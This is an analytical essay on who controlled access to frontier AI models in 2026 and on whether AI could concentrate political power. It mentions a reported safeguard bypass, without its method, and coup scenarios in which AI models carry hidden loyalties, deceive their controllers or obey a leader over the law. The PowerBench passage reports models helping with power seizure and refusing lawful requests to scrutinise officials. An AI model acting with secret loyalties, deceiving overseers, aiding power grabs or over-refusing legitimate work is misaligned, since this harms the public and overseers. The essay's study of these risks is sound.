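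Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 40 people, many of them prominent in computer security, signed a letter making a similar point. The signatories, led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

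The government worried that people, possibly including Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies, could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for attacks. The worry was reasonable even if this particular report was weak evidence for it. Anthropic itself says it probably can't make any model impossible to misuse.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. A source quoted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) said there were more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies. The administration had not disclosed how it would vet them. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

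In return, Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work beside government testers, and set aside significant compute for them. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

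### OpenAI's approved customers

Before the controls on Anthropic ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened a preview for selected customers on 26 June.

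Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. Quartz (2026) reports that there would be 20, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman evidently thought the government had the final say. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

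OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused, because two weeks earlier the government had shown that it could take a competitor's best models off the market in an evening. OpenAI judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one.

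OpenAI said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what the company described as a green light from the government.

### Who had a say

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos and which questions Fable would answer. It could also refuse the government. Earlier in the year, it had declined to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limited use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted requests to withdraw Fable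 voluntarily.

But when the government issued an order, Anthropic complied the same day. Bove points out that the company's plans to sell shares to the public gave it a further reason to end the dispute, since investors would worry about a product that the government might switch off at any time.

Users had no part in either decision, though the company and the government could each deny them access. A French hospital that relied on Fable 5 had no vote in American elections, could not negotiate with the Commerce Department, and got no warning. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

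Users could still switch to Anthropic's other models or to a competitor's, and an open-weight model on a company's own machines would have kept working. Someone who used Fable 5 to write letters probably lost very little, but a company halfway through using it to rewrite its software could lose weeks of work. Greenberg Traurig warned that even switching to another Claude model might require new legal and technical checks.

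### Access at the end of 2026

OpenAI restricted its next major model, Astra, on its own initiative. In September it announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features of the model, the first it had rated "Critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with different safeguards. They cost the same, so nobody can get Mythos by paying more. Anthropic had selected the first users itself. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

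Fable and Mythos are nearly equal for most work. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research. On restricted subjects, the gap is large and may be growing. Most Claude applications still send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, while vetted users have moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Mythos's score on one cybersecurity test rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

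Not even vetted customers can use the models that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't released. On 5 December the companies jointly announced that, while testing such models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They had consulted the American government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

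| Who | What they can use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Any paying user | Fable 5.2, with older models answering many questions on cybersecurity and biology | Anthropic |
| Organisations that pass verification | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own researchers | Unreleased models and what they discover | Anthropic, which consults the government on some disclosures |

A bank can follow the companies' advice and move to the new standards, but it can't tell which of its current systems are most exposed, so it has to guess what to replace first. Changing provider wouldn't help, because both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A customer who wants that help is in the same position as if there were only one provider.

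### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting a model is that a few people could use it to do enormous harm. Suppose 100 million people can use a model without safeguards and one in ten million wants to attack hospitals. Those ten attackers would have an advantage even if defenders had the same model, because each attacker needs to find only one flaw that nobody has fixed, while defenders have to find them all.

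Blocking dangerous questions doesn't solve this, because defenders ask the same questions as attackers. A security engineer and a criminal may both want to know whether a program has a flaw and whether anyone could exploit it. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic reports that its models were good at predicting how changes to a harmless virus used in gene therapy would affect its outer shell, and warns that this ability could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A provider that looks only at the question must either refuse the engineer or help the criminal, unless it also knows who is asking. This is the best argument for tiered access over keeping a model from everyone.

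Restriction also gives defenders time. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it can fix 150 a month. With a five-month head start, they fix 750, leaving 250 for attackers. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have all 1,000 to choose from. The defenders selected for access to Mythos Preview had a head start of about five months.

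The head start may have to be longer for cryptography, because organisations must replace the vulnerable method everywhere they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Many organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer. In August, more than 100 organisations, including both companies, signed an open letter urging businesses and governments to make cyber defence an immediate priority, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

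Finally, a company can loosen a restriction later, as Anthropic did between April and June, but it can't take back a published method of attack. So when nobody knows how dangerous a new ability is, it makes sense to start by restricting access.

These arguments are strong, but they support limiting only particular abilities, and only while defenders can use the time. The head start is worth less once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, or if the people who run the software don't install the fixes. The arguments also don't justify withdrawing an entire model over an ability that other models on sale also have. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order kept Fable 5 from novelists and accountants, while attackers could still get the reported ability from other models.

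### The case against

Someone who wants access needs to know what will qualify them. In June, Anthropic had no formal programme for deciding who would get Mythos 5, and the government hadn't explained how it would choose the organisations that got the model back. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Critics also fear that officials could use such a system to favour some companies over others. Without published criteria, nobody could tell whether this happened in June.

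Large companies also tend to get access first, and they can use it to win business as well as to protect the public. Suppose two security firms compete for a hospital's contract, and each spends a day looking for flaws in its network. The firm with Mythos finds 50 and the other finds 10. The hospital will choose the first, even if the second has better engineers. The winner then has more money and experience, which may help it qualify for the next restricted model. Even if the model made the people with access to it more equal, it would not help the engineers at the second firm.

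How serious this is depends on how quickly access spreads. Anthropic expanded access from a small group of partners in April to more than 200 organisations in June, and had an application process by November, so a firm that is refused at first may not have to wait long. But a few months can matter a great deal when the strongest model changes several times a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also profit from the arrangement because, as Axios notes, it lets them sell abilities they consider too dangerous for general release.

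People who lose access may have nobody to appeal to. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing access to a restricted cyber model, after having it for more than a month, because of a fault that OpenAI had confirmed. The user had to go through verification again and was found ineligible. Support staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user reported the same problem in August. Two complaints don't show how often this happens, but any vetting system makes mistakes. One that correctly approves 98% of legitimate researchers would still refuse 200 out of 10,000.

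Restricting access can also make the technology less safe. Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only a few companies and their chosen partners can study the strongest models, fewer people can find their flaws. The Amazon report is a small example, since outsiders found a weakness that Anthropic then fixed. This is a good reason to include independent researchers among the vetted users, but it does little to justify giving everyone a model without safeguards.

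### What fairer rules would contain

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It wants the same rules for every frontier developer, so that officials can't punish one company for an ability its competitors also sell. OpenAI has asked for a "repeatable process" for future releases. An executive order of 2 June moved toward this by directing agencies to create a framework under which developers could voluntarily show the government powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release.

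To decide how serious a safeguard bypass is, Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could discover it.

On Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the June order would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A government that had to apply such a scale before withdrawing a model would at least need to compare it with other models on sale. But the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models, so someone independent should check how they score their own products. The scale also covers only how dangerous a bypass is, so it doesn't help decide who should have access.

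These proposals would constrain the government much more than the companies. Anthropic asks for clear rules before officials can stop a release, but its June proposals include no outside appeal for researchers the company turns away. Roytburg and Nolan's critics want published criteria and a way to appeal, and their objections apply equally to private vetting. A fair system would require both companies and officials to publish what qualifies an applicant, give reasons for a refusal and let someone else review the decision. It would also reserve some places for small firms and independent researchers, and tell users whenever a safeguard changes the answer they get.

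If restrictions are meant to give defenders time to prepare, they should probably also expire. Whoever imposes a limit could set a review date and be required to show then that more time would still help. An emergency order could take effect at once, as the one in June did, as long as officials had to present their evidence to a reviewer within days.

Some of that evidence would have to stay secret. Nobody could publish the details of the cryptographic weaknesses to prove that withholding them was justified. But a court or a small panel with security clearance could examine them in private and publish its decision. The court or panel would need cryptographers who work for neither the companies nor the agencies involved, and enough computing power to test the models' abilities.

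## Whether capable individuals can hold concentrated power to account

A court can overturn a decision to withdraw an AI model only if companies and officials obey the court. They obey partly because they depend on many other people: staff to do the work, taxpayers to fund it, and police and soldiers to enforce orders. If AI ended that dependence, people could lose political influence no matter how well they used AI themselves.

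### The leverage argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and large companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence protects people even when nobody is voting. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that labour is valuable to its owner partly because nobody can seize it. A ruler can lock up a worker, for example, but can't take and use the worker's skill.

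Suppose a bus drivers' strike costs a city $1 million a day. If self-driving buses could cover 90% of the routes, the same strike would cost the city $100,000 a day. The drivers could all use AI to write better leaflets and find temporary work, but the city could wait much longer than before.

People's bargaining power depends on how well they can manage without the other side and how well the other side can manage without them. AI gives the optimists' tenant and programmer more bargaining power by helping them manage alone. But the drivers lose bargaining power because AI helps the city manage without them, and becoming more equal to one another doesn't restore it.

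The argument has five premises, and four of them are forecasts.

| Premise | Status | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and firms treat people better partly because they need them | Claim about history | Some states that don't need much tax still treat people well |
| AI will be able to do most work, including that of officials and soldiers | Forecast | Experts' dates vary enormously |
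| Leaders will use it to replace people | Forecast | Laws and voters may prevent this |
| Elections, courts and rights will then weaken | Forecast | Strong institutions may survive |
| People's own use of AI won't make up for the loss | Forecast | Access to AI may stay broad |

On the second premise, Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of leading AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance of AI automating all human occupations by 2116. These answers to similar questions are 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much confidence. Hadshar also told the interviewer that if AI stopped improving, only moderate concentration of power would be a concern. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption they share.

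Kulveit and colleagues base the third premise on competition. A company that keeps people in charge will lose to one that lets faster AI systems decide, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. They don't expect everyone to become poor. In what they call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities.

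The fifth premise matters most for whether AI makes individuals more equal. Hadshar accepts that there would be little need to worry about concentration of power if AI empowered everyone equally, but expects rich people to buy far more compute and turn it directly into work, without having to recruit, persuade or manage anyone. This is how the owner gains an advantage in the thousand-people example.

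### What oil states suggest

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

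Norway, one of the richest democracies in the world, gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the poorest countries, gets about a third from mining. So the source of a government's money doesn't determine how it treats people. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not.

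Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a fall in the government's need for taxpayers, but weaker evidence about AI, because the country still needs human police, judges and tax officials, any of whom can refuse an unlawful order. The research on Oman that Drago and Laine quote also suggests that autocrats provide welfare when they fear for their own survival. AI that could predict and suppress protests would remove much of that fear.

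Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share approached the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on people's wages.

### Seizing power with few helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group controlling advanced AI could seize power because it would no longer need many people to cooperate. Coup leaders now have to persuade some soldiers to join and others not to resist. AI systems doing the work of soldiers and officials could follow orders without being persuaded.

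Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article describes several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey the leader personally instead of the law. The head of an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which they would pass on to the successors they helped build, and then sell the models to the government. Or a group with much better AI than anyone else might hack a country's military systems.

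This would probably not be easy. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and most people who are powerful now would lose from one, so they have good reason to prevent it. Armed forces may be slow to trust AI with weapons. The plotters would also have to trust it, and a system that deceives everyone else might deceive them too. Hadshar replies that rivalry between countries could rush governments into using AI before anyone could test it properly, and that testing may not reveal a hidden loyalty. Nobody has seized a country this way, so the argument depends on what future systems could do and who could change their instructions.

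Power could also concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, compares AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Mainframes were large, expensive and closely associated with corporations and the military, but hobbyists later helped turn computers into small machines that individuals could own. AI has been moving in the opposite direction, because developers make models more intelligent by using more chips, data and electricity. If only a few organisations can afford the best systems, they may capture most of the value and control.

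Barak calls this a possible "default path" but doesn't consider it inevitable, since legislators and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency to keep power spread out. The comparison also understates how quickly home computers become able to run models with existing abilities, so rising costs favour the owners most where having the newest model matters.

### What AI gives citizens

The opposing case is that AI makes it much cheaper to check what powerful people do. Suppose a city overcharges 10,000 households by $300 each. No household would pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover $300, but if AI can prepare a sound claim for $20, every household has reason to sue, and the city faces a bill of $3 million. A resident could also have AI read ten years of budgets and contracts, find that one supplier always wins, and draft a request for the missing records.

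In these cases, AI helps people because they can act without organising first. But a court still has to hear the claims, and officials have to release the records. The city can also use AI to contest all 10,000 claims. If AI made laws much more complicated, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people might need it just to understand their legal position.

AI might also help people settle on what they want from a government. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and campaigners helped to produce a fairer system through public consultation, but the process took 20 years.

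### The deliberation experiment

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method, which Google DeepMind tested on 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predictions as votes and showed the group the top statements. Members chose one and criticised it, the system revised it, and they voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

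Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population. The system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after processing the criticisms it tended to give minorities too much weight.

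The experiment measured people's opinions of the statements and how far their views converged, but not whether the statements would make good policy or whether a government would act on them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who already know the subject. A group could therefore agree on something false. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

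The method also takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must read, write and return as the discussion develops. If a million people spent 15 minutes each on one question, the total would be 250,000 hours. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives to take part for them, but people would need to know that their representative was faithful to them rather than to the company running it.

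Control of the mediator matters for the same reason. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that changing the rule for combining rankings can give some views more weight. This is useful if a community chooses the rule openly, but a company or government that can change the rule unnoticed can influence the mediator's account of what people want.

### Acting together

Even people who agree may have little power unless they act together. Suppose 1,000 tenants want lower rents, and the landlord would have to negotiate if 600 of them withheld payment. A tenant who stops paying alone risks eviction and achieves nothing, while one who keeps paying during a successful strike gets the lower rent without the risk. So each tenant can be excellent at using AI and still wait for the others to go first.

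AI could help the tenants find one another and collect pledges that take effect only when 600 people have signed, but the tenants would still have to keep those pledges when eviction notices arrive. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes two encouraging studies of easier forms of participation, neither of which required people to risk anything. In one, AI suggestions for rewording messages improved conversations between political opponents without changing their views on policy. In the other, recommending comments to users of an online discussion platform increased participation.

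Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested AI in a game where cooperation cost money. They recruited 1,283 people to play five-round games in groups of up to five. In every round, each player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute towards preventing a flood. A group of five needed 30 tokens to prevent it. If the group reached that total, everyone kept their remaining tokens. If it didn't, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost them.

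If all five players gave 6 tokens each, they each kept 4. If nobody gave anything, they each kept only 2 on average. But if four players gave 8 each, the fifth could give nothing and keep all 10, so everyone had a reason to let the others contribute.

An AI assistant that encouraged cooperation raised contributions and helped more groups succeed, especially when it adapted its arguments to how selfish or generous each player had been in an earlier test. The benefit faded after the first few rounds. When the researchers told the assistant to encourage selfishness instead, the harm was larger than the benefit had been and lasted much longer.

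This casts doubt on the claim that AI will help people organise, because a landlord or government only has to discourage enough people from joining. But the participants were strangers playing for at most $2.50 in bonuses, and tenants who know and trust one another may be harder to divide. Møller and colleagues also tested persuasion, not AI's ability to handle paperwork or find other people with the same complaint.

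Governments can also use AI against people who organise. Etzioni's GeekWire column cites a study, "AI-tocracy", which found that local unrest in China led officials to buy facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

### Whom the models help

People who want to challenge power also need AI models to agree to help them. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 576 requests for help with shifting power, in settings from workplaces to governments, and 192 others that didn't involve shifting power but that models often refuse. The requests gave a goal but no method, so a model couldn't refuse because the method was illegal or violent. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained any significant help.

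| What the user wants | Share of requests the models refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something else that models often refuse | 20.3% |

All 24 models had the same order of refusal rates across three kinds of power-shifting request. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% across models, so when one model refuses, a user may only need to try another.

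The models also responded differently depending on who asked:

- **Existing power.** Models refused somewhat more often when the user was already powerful. By the researchers' estimate, a model that refused a newcomer 10% of the time would refuse a dominant user about 17% of the time. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.032), and the effect wasn't clear for any single kind of request.
- **Nationality.** Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help take power away from the United States and its allies than from China and its allies. The refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.
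- **AI agents.** The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent seeking to shift power.
- **Language.** Individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, but they differed on which, so the averages across models were similar.

These results somewhat support the hope that AI could take over the role of the soldier who refuses an unlawful order. However, the models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society, and whoever controls a model can retrain it to refuse less. A user can also lie about being a newcomer or a human.

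AI models' caution about shifting power could also make it harder to hold officials to account. A resident who wants a corrupt mayor removed is asking to reduce someone else's power, just as a jealous rival might. Models refused power-shifting requests more often when they concerned government than they did in the average setting. A good safeguard would have to distinguish requests that support lawful scrutiny from requests that help someone escape it.

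Martorell and colleagues tested only the first answer to each request, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching reasoning on lowered refusal rates on average. The judge agreed with the majority of human markers on 88% of a sample of 60 answers. Refusal rates don't measure how useful the help was, or whether it changed who held power.

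### Remedies at different links

Proposed remedies act on different links between owning AI and having power over other people.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership | AI profits and private wealth | People receive income even if nobody needs their work |
| Competition rules | Market share and control over terms | Customers can leave a provider |
| Public compute | Owning chips and running strong models | Outsiders can develop and check AI |
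| Collective bargaining | Individual dependence on AI companies | People can refuse terms together |
| Limits on secret internal use | Unreleased models and unchecked advantage | Outsiders can see a power grab coming |

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses shared ownership through public funds and "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a stake in companies. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, so the idea can work on a large scale. The objection is that income doesn't give citizens leverage. A government that no longer needs its citizens could cut their payments, and shares without votes would give them no say in how companies use AI.

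How a government pays for such a fund also matters. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), taxing profits doesn't change how many jobs firms automate. If replacing a worker adds $10,000 to profit, a 30% tax still leaves the firm $7,000 better off. A charge of $12,000 for each automated job would make the firm keep the worker. A profit tax can therefore spread the gains from automation, but it won't preserve the leverage workers have because firms need them.

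Competition rules could block mergers, stop companies from favouring their own products and make it easier to change provider. These rules would give people more protection as customers. But competition also pushes firms to replace workers, and bus drivers could have as little bargaining power with ten rival AI companies in the market as with only one.

Public compute would let universities, courts and small companies run strong models without relying on a large cloud provider. Konwinski's research commons is one version, and 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in more democracies so that no single country controls them all. But whoever decides who gets to use the chips would need to be independent, or officials could reward their supporters and refuse their critics.

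*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over the use of their data. These organisations could demand payment and limits on what developers build with the data. The proposal would need clearer competition law, since regulators might treat such a coalition as an illegal cartel. It is the only one of the five remedies that directly addresses the coordination problem, but it also suffers from it, because a developer that can get similar information from people outside the coalition has little reason to negotiate.

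80,000 Hours proposes limiting developers' secret use of the models they keep for themselves by making companies disclose what their systems can do and how they use them, protecting employees who report abuses, and giving legislators and auditors access to the strongest models. This access is the most direct safeguard against secret loyalties, because outsiders could test the models before a government relied on them. But it could also move power from companies to officials, who used their power abruptly in the June 2026 shutdown. Courts and legislators would therefore need access, not just the agencies that answer to the head of government.

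Any of these remedies would be easier to win while governments and companies still need people. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, argues that the tax must pass before governments get most of their revenue from AI and lose their reason to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national output at about 60%, where it has stayed for more than a century. Workers and voters therefore still have leverage to demand voting shares or a legal right to inspect the strongest models.
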